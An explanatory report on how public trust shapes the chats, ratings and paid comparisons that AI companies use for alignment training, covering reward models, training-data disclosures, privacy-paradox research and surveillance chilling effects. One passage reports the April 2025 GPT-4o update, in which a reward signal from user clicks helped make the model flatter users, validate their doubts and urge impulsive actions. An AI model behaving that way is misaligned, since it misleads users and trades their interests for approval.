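# How public trust shapes the data and feedback available for aligning AI systems

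## How conversations and ratings become training data for alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make an AI system behave as people want it to. For chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, much of that effort goes into alignment training, which comes after a model has learned to predict text. Companies need data from people for this stage, and some of it comes from the public: the conversations people have with chatbots, the ratings they click, and the judgments of people paid to compare answers.

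People can choose whether to supply conversations and ratings. A person who doubts that a company will treat their data acceptably can avoid the product, refuse permission for training, leave embarrassing details out of a question, or rate carelessly. If people who do these things differ from those who don't, the remaining data misrepresent the public, an error statisticians call selection bias. How much of this happens with real chatbots is an empirical question, and the answer depends first on how data get from users into training.

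### From text predictor to assistant

A newly trained language model, or base model, can continue almost any text but is a poor assistant. Given a question, it may continue with five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company turns a base model into a usable chatbot. OpenAI first trains the model to imitate a broad set of ideal answers written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, software scores each answer, and an update makes higher-scoring answers more likely. The scores combine several "reward signals", which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules of behaviour, and whether users like it.

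A program can check whether a sum is correct but not whether a letter of condolence is tactful, so developers usually ask people to judge qualities like tact by comparing answers. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use many of these choices, called preference data, to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. In the standard formula, the difference between two answers' scores determines the predicted probability that a rater will prefer one to the other. Developers then use the reward model to score the chatbot's answers, including millions that no person will ever read, and train the chatbot to produce answers with higher scores.

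It matters who compares the responses because the reward model extends those raters' preferences to everyone's questions, and it has no information about what people who didn't take part would have chosen.

User ratings can strongly influence a model's behaviour, as an OpenAI update showed in April 2025. The company updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April, three days after completing the release. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a fuller account on 2 May, it said that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check, and that user feedback "can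 sometimes favor more agreeable responses". The company did not determine how much the clicks contributed.

Users' reactions also influenced the decision to launch the update. OpenAI tests candidate models with a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between side-by-side answers and their patterns of use. Those users liked the update. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI followed the users' feedback and launched it. Users who give feedback therefore influence both what a model learns and which model a company releases.

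### What each public input contributes

Conversation logs, the stored exchanges between users and a chatbot, mainly contribute questions. They record what people want help with in their own words, including needs that no employee would have thought to write down. This makes logs the natural source of what researchers call coverage, the share of a population, or of its topics and needs, that a data set includes. Logs are a weaker record of answer quality, because a user who leaves after one answer may have been satisfied or may have given up.

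Ratings inside the product add the user's own judgment of a response. Only the user knows whether advice about a landlord or a knee problem fit their situation. But ratings come only from users who choose to give them, often before they have tried the advice, and a thumbs-up or thumbs-down alone doesn't explain why they liked or disliked the response.

When a company recruits raters, it picks the prompts, writes the instructions and pays for a judgment on every item, so it can get feedback on rare or dangerous topics that ordinary users seldom rate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists three jobs for such workers: choosing between answers, evaluating safety, and adversarial testing, which means trying to provoke bad behaviour. These workers have no personal stake in the questions. A paid rater judging advice about somebody else's divorce can assess tone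 and accuracy but has to guess what the person needed.

The three inputs also reveal different amounts of personal information. A log may contain a medical history, and a rating can include the whole log. A paid comparison mostly shows the rater's opinions. Distrust of a company's data handling should therefore affect the logs most, though this is an inference from what each input contains, and no one has measured the effect across all three.

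### One conversation's route

Suppose a man asks ChatGPT, on his personal account, whether he can stop taking an antidepressant before a long trip. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on this conversation unless he has opted out or used a "Temporary Chat." It excludes conversations from business accounts by default.

The company stores the exchange and, before training, takes steps to reduce the personal information in it. Outsiders can't easily tell how well this works for a chat like his. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025), an account of a study of six US developers' privacy policies, reports that only some say they remove identifying information before training. Filtering can also make the data less useful for alignment. The man's question is still intact without his name, but a good answer depends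 on the name of the drug.

A person may then read the chat. OpenAI allows authorised staff to look at conversations to improve model performance, unless the user has opted out. Google has human reviewers, some from outside service providers, look at part of the data it collects from Gemini users. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compared the policies and screens of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek and found that all five providers reserve the right to have people review chats. OpenAI and Google both advise users not to enter sensitive or confidential material that they would not want a reviewer to see. The advice is sensible, but users who follow it leave the details of their hardest questions out of the logs.

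Once the man's question has been reviewed, developers could use it as a prompt for reinforcement learning, or have a pharmacist write an ideal answer to it. They could also show recruited raters two answers and ask which is better, or set the question aside as a test. Companies seldom confirm which of these they do. OpenAI says that ChatGPT improves by "further training on the conversations people have with it", but doesn't name the stage of training. Anthropic is more specific about one use. Its *Is my data used for model training?* says the company may use conversations flagged for safety review to train models for its Safeguards team, which enforces its usage rules.

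If the man clicks thumbs-down because the answer ignored withdrawal symptoms, OpenAI can use the entire conversation for training, even if he had opted out. Anthropic stores the whole of a rated conversation for up to five years, separates it from the user's ID before using it, and does not combine it with the user's other chats. Choosing the better of two side-by-side answers works similarly, and *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) describes both kinds of feedback as automatic consent. Most people think of rating an answer and donating a conversation as separate acts, but these products combine them.

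### What the laboratories disclose

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content on an official form. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that developers must state whether they trained on user interactions, what kinds of data the interactions included (such as text or images) and which products they came from. The form has no field for the amount of user interaction data.

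Companies were slow to comply. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports an exhaustive search that found five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer. Fines became possible in August 2026, and the three best-known laboratories have now filed summaries. The table draws on those summaries, Anthropic's system card and Google's model card.

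| Developer and model | Public conversations | Human judgments and expert work | Machine-made or checkable material | Amount from each source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | May include ChatGPT and Codex interactions | Data from vendors and experienced professionals | Synthetic data from GPT-5.4, 5.5, 5.6 and specialised models | Not stated |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | Chats and coding sessions that users rate or allow | Preference data; paid workers who choose between answers | Synthetic data, partly from unreleased models | Not stated |
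| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | Chats with Gemini Apps | Human-preference data | Synthetic data from Gemini 3 models; theorem-proving data | Not stated |

In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI answers no when asked whether it trained on interactions with the model itself, and yes when asked about its other products. Anthropic answers yes to both questions in its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), and adds that it may use data from employees' work with internal versions. The two companies may read the question about the model itself differently, since a model that is not yet on sale has few users outside the company. Either way, the yes and no answers are a poor basis for comparing the companies.

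Documents about the same model can differ in whether they disclose training on user chats. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 lists internet data, public and private datasets and synthetic data but does not mention user chats, while the European summary for the same model mentions them. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) confirms the use of both Gemini chats and human-preference data, but does not specify whether those preferences came from users, contractors or staff.

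All three companies have sources of training data or feedback that need no new contributions from the public. One is AI-written feedback, in which a model judges answers against written principles. Anthropic has described using a "constitution" both to guide Claude's training and to judge outputs. Another is work that a machine can check. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* mentions reinforcement learning on problem-solving and theorem-proving data, where a program can often confirm a result without human judgment. The published documents do not show whether such sources now supply most of the data and feedback or mainly improve mathematics and code. In the first case, losing public trust does less harm than it once did, but in the second, the public still supplies most of the evidence on tact, advice and disputed values.

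The total volume of user chats in training data would not show how much they affect a model. OpenAI and Anthropic each report more than 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text. User chats could be a tiny share of that and still matter a great deal in alignment training, where a single extra reward signal may have helped make GPT-4o flatter users. A useful disclosure would give the weight of each data source at each stage of training.

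Companies have disclosed even less under California's disclosure law. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* names users, human trainers, researchers and synthetic data as sources in a few paragraphs, but gives no proportions. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) judges the companies' filings under that law too vague to support any change in training practice. The AI Accountability Lab, the group behind the January search, grades the European summaries from A+ to F in its *GPAI Training Transparency* project. It has given D+ for usefulness to every OpenAI and Anthropic summary it has graded. The lab has found 80 summaries and lists 46 models that lack one. The developer Pleias scored A+ on both of the lab's measures, so the European form allows more useful answers.

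### Trust in what?

"Trust in AI" can mean at least three things. Data trust is a person's expectation that a company will handle their data in ways they would accept, and it is the only one of the three that directly affects whether people share data. Trust in answers is the belief that what the chatbot writes is accurate. A general attitude to AI is broader than either and includes hopes and fears about jobs, art or the future of humanity.

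Trusting a chatbot's answers is different from being willing to share data with the company that runs it, and both are different from approving of AI in general. A nurse may find a chatbot's answers excellent and still refuse to let the company train on her questions. A student may think the answers are unreliable, use them anyway, and not care who reads the logs. Someone who dislikes AI on principle may never open an account, however strong the privacy policy is. A survey with only the question "Do you trust AI?" can't distinguish between these attitudes.

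Data trust is hard to isolate in surveys of chatbot use. Christakis cites a 2024 Deloitte survey of nearly 4,000 US consumers, in which 62% of those who used generative AI said they would talk to a chatbot about their own medical matters. Their willingness may reflect data trust, but it may equally reflect trust in the answers or the cost of seeing a doctor. Respondents also named data privacy and security as the main condition for trusting the technology, which makes data trust part of a broader question about trust in the technology. Christakis also cites a 2024 Consumer Reports survey with direct questions about data handling, in which 45% of US adults thought chatbot companies should never store health information and fewer than 29% accepted its use for training. Christakis knows of no large, nationally representative study of what users believe happens to their chats after they send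 them. Data trust is an expectation and can be mistaken, so a person may confide freely under a policy they would reject if they read it.

### Four decisions

Distrust can affect whether a person uses the product, whether they permit training, whether they write candidly, and whether they rate honestly. For recruited raters, it can affect whether they take the work and whether they answer as they really think.

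The chance that a person's conversations are available for training is the chance that they use the product, multiplied by the chance that they permit training given that they use it. Two more factors give the chance that the company gets a candid conversation with an honest rating attached:

P(candid and honestly rated) = P(use) × P(permit | use) × P(candid | use, permit) × P(honest rating | use, permit, candid)

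The vertical bar means "given that". Conditional probabilities are necessary because the decisions are related. People who permit training are probably more candid than people who refuse. The following example uses invented figures for two groups of 1,000 people each, one trusting and one distrustful.

| Decision | Trusting | Distrustful |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the chatbot | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Permits training, given use | 0.90 | 0.60 |
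| Writes candidly, given both | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Gives an honest rating, given all three | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Product | 0.324 | 0.101 |

In the trusting group, 324 people contribute candid, honestly rated conversations, compared with about 101 in the distrustful group. Trusting people are at most one and a half times as likely to cooperate at any single step, but these differences compound into a more than threefold gap. Distrustful people make up half of the population but 24% of this part of the data.

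When people stay away or refuse permission, their data are missing, and a company that knows its population can at least notice the shortfall. Guarded conversations are harder to detect because they look like any others. In the example, 108 of the 360 distrustful people who permit training write guardedly (30%), compared with 10% in the trusting group. False ratings are worse still, because they enter the preference data as real preferences.

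The multiplication leaves out people who refuse permission but still rate a response. Of the 600 distrustful users, 240 refused permission. If 5% of those click thumbs up or down anyway, a policy like OpenAI's makes 12 more people's conversations available. The multiplication also leaves out the chance that the company picks an eligible conversation for alignment training, a figure that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published.

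## Whether stated privacy concern predicts what people share

The example of trusting and distrustful users rests on the assumption that distrust lowers cooperation at every step. Some privacy research casts doubt on this by describing a "privacy paradox", in which people's stated concern about privacy does not predict what they share. If that holds for chatbots, worried people supply about as much data as everyone else, and a fall in public trust would do little to change whom the data represent.

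Privacy concern, or worry about how personal data are used, overlaps with low data trust but differs from it. A person can trust a company to keep its promises and still worry that hackers will steal its records. Most of the research measures concern, so it is only indirect evidence about data trust.

### What the paradox claims

Dienlin, Masur and Trepte, in *A longitudinal analysis of the privacy paradox*, trace the idea of a privacy paradox to Acquisti and Grossklags, who argued in 2003 that very few people protect their personal information even when protection costs little. Barnes popularised the term "privacy paradox" in 2006, writing about young people on social networks. Norberg, Horne and Horne (2007) were among the first to test the paradox explicitly, and found a mismatch between concern and behaviour. Their subtitle, "Personal information disclosure intentions versus behaviors",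 refers to a gap between what people intend to disclose and what they actually disclose. Later research has mostly compared behaviour with attitudes, often a general worry about privacy.

The gap between what people plan to share and what they do share differs from the gap between their privacy concern and what they share. Someone who plans to withhold a phone number and then gives it out to get a delivery has failed to keep to a plan, but someone who worries about privacy and does the same may have decided that the delivery was worth it.

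The paradox also has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, concern doesn't predict sharing at all, so the correlation between them is zero. (A correlation, written r, runs from −1 to 1, and is negative here if more worried people share less.) In the weak form, more worried people share only slightly less, so knowing how worried someone is barely helps to predict what they share.

Most people are often observed to be worried about privacy and to share a lot anyway, but this doesn't establish either form of the paradox. Suppose 100 chatbot users all rate their concern at 4 or 5 out of 5. The 50 who answer 4 discuss their health with the chatbot, and the 50 who answer 5 never do. All 100 are worried and half of them share, yet their level of concern perfectly predicts whether they share. Testing the paradox requires comparing more worried people with less worried people, or the same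 person at more and less worried times.

### How large the correlation is

*Online Privacy Concerns and Privacy Management* (Baruh, Secinti and Cemalcilar, 2017) is a meta-analysis that pools 166 studies from 34 countries, with 75,269 participants. Privacy concern did not predict whether people used social networks, but more concerned people were less likely to use online services in general, shared less information and took more protective measures. Across 37 of the studies, the pooled correlation between concern and information sharing was −0.13 (95% confidence interval −0.18 to −0.07).

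A correlation of −0.13 is small and means that concern accounts for less than 2% of the variation in sharing. If concern and sharing both follow a normal distribution, about 46% of the more worried half of the population share more than the median person does, compared with 54% of the less worried half. If a company received data only from the half of the public that shares most, that group's average concern would be about a tenth of a standard deviation below the public's, or less than a tenth of a point on a typical five-point scale.

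Small correlations also help explain why studies disagree. Dienlin and colleagues calculate that a study needs 762 people to have a 95% chance of detecting a correlation of −0.13. The median study in Baruh's collection had 300, which gives it about a 61% chance. Nearly two in five studies of that size would therefore find no significant relation, and could report a paradox, even if the true correlation were −0.13 everywhere.

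A second meta-analysis reached the opposite conclusion. In *A meta-analysis to explore privacy cognition and information disclosure of internet users*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2020) found a pooled correlation of −0.063 and said that the paradox exists. Their argument depended on comparing two models of how concern might affect disclosure. In the first, concern affected disclosure only through people's intention to disclose. The second added a direct path from concern to disclosure. They reported that the second model fitted the data badly and concluded that concern does not affect behaviour.

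Dienlin and Sun (2021) pointed out in a published comment, *Does the privacy paradox exist?*, that the poor fit reported for the second model was impossible. The model had enough paths to reproduce the observed correlations exactly, and it fitted perfectly when they reran it. They also objected to judging the paradox only by the direct path from worry to sharing, because worry can also reduce sharing by making people intend to share less. The plain correlation between worry and sharing, which includes both routes, was −0.063 and differed significantly from zero (p = 0.034).

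Dienlin and Sun suggested a better test than statistical significance. They treated correlations between −0.05 and 0.05 as too small to matter and checked where each confidence interval fell. Baruh's interval lies wholly outside that range, which is evidence against the strong form of the paradox. Yu's interval, from −0.12 to about −0.01, lies partly inside it, so it rules out a meaningful positive relation but does not show whether there is a small negative relation or none. In a separate calculation, Yu's data were about four times as probable under a small negative correlation as under a correlation of zero. Yu and colleagues had not published the results of the individual studies, so Dienlin and Sun could not check the pooled figures.

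### Changes within one person

Both meta-analyses rely largely on surveys that compare different people at one point in time. But a loss of trust is a change within a person, and comparing different people does not reliably show its effect. For example, worried people may share less because they are older, in which case making a young person more worried might not change how much that person shares.

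Dienlin and colleagues addressed this problem with a German panel. They surveyed the same people three times at six-month intervals, from May 2014 to May 2015, and analysed 1,403 of them. Participants rated their concern and said how often they disclosed ten kinds of information online, including their name, address, and medical and financial information. The researchers separated each person's average over the three surveys from their departures from it, to test whether people shared less than they usually did when they were more concerned than usual. For example, someone whose concern averaged 3.5 but was 4.5 in the first survey would count as more concerned than usual at that time.

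People who were more worried than others shared slightly less (a standardised coefficient of −0.09, on the same scale as a correlation). When people were more worried than usual, they also shared slightly less than usual (−0.10). But a rise in concern did not predict less sharing in the next survey, six months later (0.01, p = 0.68). Concern may affect sharing more quickly than surveys six months apart can capture, or it may have no lasting effect. People could share slightly less for a short time after a company loses their trust, but this panel provides no evidence that the drop would last.

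Dienlin and colleagues read their results as evidence against the paradox, which is fair for the strong form but generous overall. They had decided in advance that effects smaller than 0.10 in either direction would be too small to support their hypotheses. The effect in the comparison between people was −0.09, and they accepted it because its confidence interval, from −0.15 to −0.02, included −0.10. Under the rule that Dienlin and Sun later proposed, this result would be inconclusive because part of the interval falls inside the range they treat as negligible. Dienlin also acknowledges in the comment on Yu that most of his own studies have found evidence against the paradox.

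Whether people thought it sensible to disclose particular items predicted sharing much better. The correlation with sharing was 0.66 between people, although it was probably inflated by asking about the same ten items in both sets of questions. Changes in this attitude did not predict sharing six months later either.

The panel also relied on people's own reports, which are often inaccurate for routine behaviour. Only 5,286 of the 14,714 people selected for the study agreed to take part in all the surveys. If the people most worried about privacy were the most likely to refuse, the study underrepresented those whose behaviour might have differed most.

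### What people authorised on Alipay

Records of actual behaviour avoid the problem of inaccurate self-reports. *The Digital Privacy Paradox* (Athey, Catalini and Tucker, 2017) describes an influential experiment. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) summarises it as showing that small incentives and small inconveniences had more influence than stated preferences on whether people protected their data. Concern may still have some effect, but the result suggests that a company can easily overcome it.

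In *The Data Privacy Paradox and Digital Demand*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) surveyed users of Alipay, the Chinese payment app, in July 2020 about their concern over sharing data with "mini-programs", and matched the answers to Alipay's long record of their choices. Alipay hosts more than two million mini-programs, which are small apps for services such as bicycle hire. When users first open one, it requests personal data, ranging from a nickname to a national ID number, and they must agree in order to use the service.

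The 2021 version of the paper reports no relationship between concern and the number of requests people authorised. The March 2022 version reports that worried users authorised more. It adds 17 months of records from after the survey, and the positive relationship appears only in those months. Once the researchers controlled for age, digital experience, gender and city, the difference between unconcerned users and one of the two worried groups was no longer statistically significant.

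The averages in the March 2022 version also let us compare the share of requests that each group refused. The request appears on the first visit, so this share is one minus the number of authorisations divided by the number of first visits.

| Stated concern | Requests seen, July 2019 to July 2020 | Authorised | Refused | Requests seen, August 2020 to December 2021 | Authorised | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
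| Not concerned | 14.3 | 11.2 | 22% | 27.8 | 22.5 | 19% |
| Concerned | 15.5 | 11.5 | 26% | 32.8 | 24.6 | 25% |
| Very concerned | 16.3 | 11.3 | 31% | 33.4 | 23.8 | 29% |

In both periods, users who were more worried about privacy refused a larger share of requests, but they authorised as many or more in total because they opened more mini-programs. The paradox therefore appears only in the totals. The refusal rates come from group averages and do not account for differences in the kinds of mini-program each group opened, so they are suggestive rather than conclusive.

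The formula for chatbots multiplies the same two quantities, the chance of use and the chance of permission. Worried people could use a chatbot more but refuse permission more often, and the company would see no shortage in the total. The data could still lack particular topics if most of the conversations they withhold are sensitive.

The Alipay sample is far from typical. The researchers sent the survey to 2.5 million active users, and 14,250 completed it. The main analysis covers the 10,875 who said they had used mini-programs. This group was more active than Alipay users in general, and it largely left out people whose worries had kept them from using mini-programs.

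### Why concerned people still share

Chen and colleagues attribute their result to demand for the services. Very concerned users opened each mini-program they had authorised on about 27% more days per month than unconcerned users did, and they may have valued the services enough to accept the risk. Among concerned and very concerned users, 64% agreed that they had to share personal data to get digital services, compared with 55% of the unconcerned. Chen and colleagues also suspect that using digital services makes people more concerned, since people who rely on many services have more data at risk. They support this with the finding that the most active users were also the most likely to cancel permissions they had already given.

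Demand for a service should have less influence on whether people let chatbot companies train on their chats. An Alipay user who refuses a request for data loses the service, but someone who refuses to let OpenAI train on their chats can keep using ChatGPT. Demand should still affect how candidly people write, because leaving out a detail such as the name of a drug gets them a worse answer. If demand is the main reason worried people share data, we would expect them to refuse training readily but still write candidly.

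A rival explanation is resignation, meaning that people worry about privacy but believe that protecting it is futile. The Alipay results count against this. Very concerned users turned down more than a quarter of requests, and only 12% of concerned and very concerned users said they authorised sharing because their information was already on many platforms, compared with 30% of unconcerned users.

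Wang, Dienlin and Metzger (2026), in *Disentangling the Paradox of the Privacy Paradox on Social Media*, tested resignation in a survey of 1,398 US social media users. They expected concern to predict protective behaviour less well among people who were cynical about privacy, but it predicted slightly better. However, their three cynicism items were about motivation, such as "I am not particularly motivated to protect my private information online". Someone could agree with that out of indifference rather than a sense of futility. Wang and colleagues also note that a 2024 study by van Ooijen and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with cynical people protecting themselves less when they felt more vulnerable to data breaches. Resignation may well affect some people, but these studies do not show that it explains the weak average relation between concern and behaviour.

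Other people may share because they do not know what happens to their data or how to stop it. In Baruh's meta-analysis, people who knew more about privacy took more protective measures. Ignorance does not explain the Alipay findings well, though, because before the survey the gap between stated concern and authorisations was wider among people with a college degree. Some ignorance may also be deliberate, because people who want to keep using a service have a reason not to read its privacy policy. A survey question about what people know cannot distinguish people who avoided the information from people who never came across it.

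The legal scholar Daniel Solove has challenged the privacy paradox. As Chen and colleagues describe his 2021 argument, people in these studies make decisions about risk in very specific contexts, while the concern they report is much more general. The two need not conflict, because a man can care about privacy in general and still give a bicycle-hire company his phone number if he judges that the risk from that company is small. His choice shows how he weighed that risk against the benefit, but it is weak evidence of how much he values privacy elsewhere.

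In the Alipay survey, 93% of respondents were very concerned about privacy in digital services generally, but only 46% were very concerned about it in the mini-programs. Wang and colleagues matched their questions more closely, comparing people's worry about companies and governments on social media with the steps they took to protect their privacy from those same institutions. The standardised coefficient was 0.24, larger than most in this literature, but the outcome was protective behaviour rather than sharing, and people reported both their worry and their behaviour in the same survey.

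Chen and colleagues argue that Solove's objection does not apply to their study because they asked about mini-programs specifically. This is partly right, but they asked about mini-programs as a class, while each authorisation was a decision about a single one. A user could worry about the class and still have a good reason to accept each of the eleven or so mini-programs they authorised in the year before the survey. Solove's argument and the demand explanation therefore complement each other, and both fit the Alipay results better than resignation or ignorance does.

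### Chatbot users

Research on chatbots is newer, and much of it reports averages. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 US ChatGPT users for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, and 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. Yet 47% said they discussed health with ChatGPT, 35% personal finances and 13% legal questions. The researchers call this a stark disconnect between concern and behaviour.

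At least 29% of the sample must have both regarded chats as sensitive and discussed their health, because 82% and 47% add up to 129%. But these people may have had good reasons to discuss it. The survey's figures also don't show whether more worried users discussed health less often than others, so concern could have had a strong effect on disclosure, a weak one or none.

The same participants also each rated 30 short scenarios in which someone passed on their ChatGPT conversations. The scenarios varied in who received the data, for what purpose and under what safeguards. Consent, anonymity and the removal of identifying details made sharing more acceptable. Neither the type of recipient, such as a hospital or a big technology company, nor the purpose, such as training future AI models, had a detectable effect. These results suggest that the recipient's reputation matters less than the procedures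 for handling the data. However, the scenarios were hypothetical, and people may react differently to a company they know.

Few people seem to act on their concern by refusing to let their data be used for training. In *Hoovered up as a data point*, Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues surveyed 211 people in the UK who used a chatbot at least monthly, and only 7% had opted out. With a sample that small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 11%. One of the researchers works at Google. Participants were generally reluctant to share sensitive information, but some found it hard to leave out details without making the chatbot less useful.

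Misunderstanding is a likelier cause of such a low rate than demand for the chatbot, since people who opt out can still use it. Many participants were wrong about what opting out or deleting a chat would do, and some believed that a model could later unlearn what they had told it, which gave them less reason to refuse in advance. Default settings probably contribute too, as experiments on consent suggest. In their written answers, participants also expressed cynicism about privacy and said the technology overwhelmed them, so resignation may play a larger part here than it did on Alipay.

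Zou, who works at the company Profound, ran the largest of these chatbot surveys in June 2026, with 1,999 US adults who used AI assistants. More than 80% said they were concerned about how companies use their conversations, and about 60% did not know whether their assistant trained on those conversations. Knowledge of training practices among the oldest users was half that among the youngest, while concern was about the same at every age.

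Zou then counted how many of five protective measures each person had taken: using temporary chats, deleting history, controlling the assistant's memory, using the assistant signed out, and paying for a plan for privacy. In a regression that held the other characteristics constant, knowing the training policy predicted 0.34 more measures, and each additional point of concern on a five-point scale predicted 0.17 more. Zou concludes that protective behaviour "tracks literacy, not concern".

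That conclusion is too strong. Knowledge is a yes-or-no variable, while concern has five levels. A two-point rise in concern predicts about as much protection as knowing the policy does, and a rise from the lowest level to the highest predicts 0.67 more measures, twice the figure for knowledge. The regression's test statistics imply nearly equal partial correlations, about 0.14 for knowledge and 0.13 for concern. More than 80% of people also chose one of the top two levels of concern, which left little variation in concern to explain behaviour.

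The direction of cause is also uncertain. Knowing the policy may lead people to protect themselves, or people may learn the policy while looking for privacy settings. An experiment that told a random half of users about the policy could separate these possibilities. Zou's five measures also omit opting out of training, the choice that bears most directly on training data. Temporary chats keep conversations out of OpenAI's training, but controlling an assistant's memory does not necessarily do so. The survey therefore links both knowledge and concern to protective behaviour in general, but does not show how much either reduces the supply of conversations for training.

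### What users would pay to keep private

Zou also measured how much users value different kinds of privacy. Each person made six choices between two imaginary plans, or could choose neither. The plans varied at random in their monthly price, whether people reviewed conversations, whether the company trained on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. From these choices Zou estimated how strongly each feature, and each dollar of price, affected the chance that someone would pick a plan. Dividing the effect of a feature by the effect of a dollar gives the feature's value in money:

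value of avoiding a feature = effect of the feature on choice ÷ effect of one dollar on choice

Users valued avoiding human review at $11.20 a month, avoiding sponsored answers at $6.46 and avoiding training at $2.97. Human review and training are the two privacy issues that concern AI companies most, and users valued avoiding the first almost four times as much as avoiding the second. Both values rose when the task was sensitive. Avoiding human review was worth $9.45 for non-sensitive tasks and $15.24 for highly sensitive ones, while avoiding training was worth $2.42 and $4.35. The most concerned users valued avoiding training at almost $7, more than twice the average, so concern did predict choices when the question was specific and the consequences were clear.

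Companies often bundle human review with training, as OpenAI does with its single opt-out. In Zou's model, a plan that excludes both practices is worth about $14 a month more than one that includes both, and human review accounts for most of the difference. A company that trained on chats without letting anyone read them might therefore lose fewer contributors, if users believed that no one was reading their chats.

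These amounts come from hypothetical purchases, and Zou treats them as relative values rather than market prices. The calculation also leaves out choices in which people rejected both plans. If the most worried people often rejected both, the averages understate how much users as a whole care about privacy.

All participants in Zou's study and the UK survey came from Prolific, an online panel whose members answer surveys for money. Zou weighted the answers to match the AI-using public in age and education. This weighting cannot correct for the absence of people who never join a panel because they dislike giving out personal information, and their behaviour would test the paradox most severely. Zou's sample also excludes people who do not use AI assistants, some of whom avoid them because of privacy worries.

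Trust may predict sharing better than concern does. *Taking Stock of Social Media Privacy*, a meta-analysis of 79 studies from 2016 to 2025 with 51,086 respondents, found that trusting users were the most likely to use social networks and disclose information about themselves. Concern was mainly associated with targeted protection. For chatbots, Zou found a large gap in trust between users and non-users. Among people who had heard of Claude but didn't use it, 41% ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76% of those who used it. Using Claude may have raised people's trust, or people may have chosen it because they already trusted it. A survey taken at a single time can't show which came first. Losing trust would reduce the data people supply only if trust comes before use.

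## Whether people avoid sensitive questions when they may be observed

The surveys in the previous section mostly measure what people share, so they can miss the questions that people decide not to ask. Lawyers use the term "chilling effect" when people refrain from lawful activity because they fear that someone will observe or punish them. If this happens with chatbots, whole topics could be missing from companies' conversation logs, even among users who permit training.

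The best-known evidence predates chatbots. In June 2013, newspapers published documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked. They described mass surveillance of the internet, including a programme called PRISM that involved major technology companies. Millions of people learned at about the same time that the government might be watching what they did online, so researchers could compare their behaviour before and after.

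### Fear of punishment and pressure to conform

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, contrasts two explanations of why people avoid lawful activities when they may be observed. In the deterrence account, which the legal scholar Frederick Schauer set out in 1978, people fear prosecution and do not trust the legal system to protect the innocent. In the conformity account, which Penney takes from Daniel Solove, surveillance makes people generally cautious. Those who feel watched tend towards what seems socially expected because they don't want an official to label them deviant or a leak to embarrass them years later.

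Fear of punishment and conformity would suppress different questions. If people fear only punishment, questions about abortion pills should fall in Texas, which bans abortion, but not in California, and questions about genital herpes should not fall in either state. If people are conforming, questions about herpes should fall in both states, and questions about abortion should fall wherever the person asking expects disapproval. Fear of punishment would therefore leave narrow gaps in the data, mostly in places with strict laws, while conformity would reduce questions about embarrassing and unpopular subjects everywhere and make people look more conventional in the logs than they are.

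The conformity account is harder to refute because it covers embarrassment, stigma, fraud and leaks, and almost any topic people avoid carries a risk of one of these. The most useful test uses a topic that is embarrassing but legally safe.

### Google searches

In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Marthews and Tucker (2014) tracked searches for 282 terms, including sensitive ones, in the United States and its ten largest trading partners. They used weekly Google Trends data for all of 2013. Some of the terms came from a list that the US Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. Independent raters judged whether searching for each term would get someone into trouble with the government, or with a friend, if the search became known.

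In the United States, searches for terms that raters thought would cause trouble with the government fell by about 5% after the revelations. In the other countries, people on average searched less for both terms like "anthrax" and personally sensitive terms like "eating disorder". Wittes's *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* (2014) reports that Tucker had expected no effect. Marthews, who ran a campaign group called Digital Fourth, had expected one.

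The American result fits deterrence, because the terms that fell were mainly those that might interest the authorities. The foreign result fits conformity better, because people in Germany and Japan don't risk American prosecution by reading about eating disorders. The study therefore gives some support to both accounts without showing which is the better explanation.

The 5% figure comes from Google Trends, which divides the searches for a term by all searches in the same place and period, then rescales the result from 0 to 100. A term can fall on this index because searches for other things increased, even if searches for it did not decrease. The average also doesn't show whether one searcher in twenty stopped using these terms completely or everyone used them slightly less. The first would be worse for a company that learns from user data, because it would remove particular people from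 that data.

Penney points out further limits. The data ended in December 2013, so they could not show whether the effect lasted. There was no true control group, because the news reached everyone. People may also have made the same searches on a search engine they did not associate with PRISM.

### Wikipedia articles

Penney tried to improve on this design with Wikipedia, which publishes actual page views. He took the terms that the Department of Homeland Security lists under terrorism, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", and found 48 matching articles in the English edition. He collected their monthly views for the 32 months from January 2012 to August 2014, which totaled more than 81 million.

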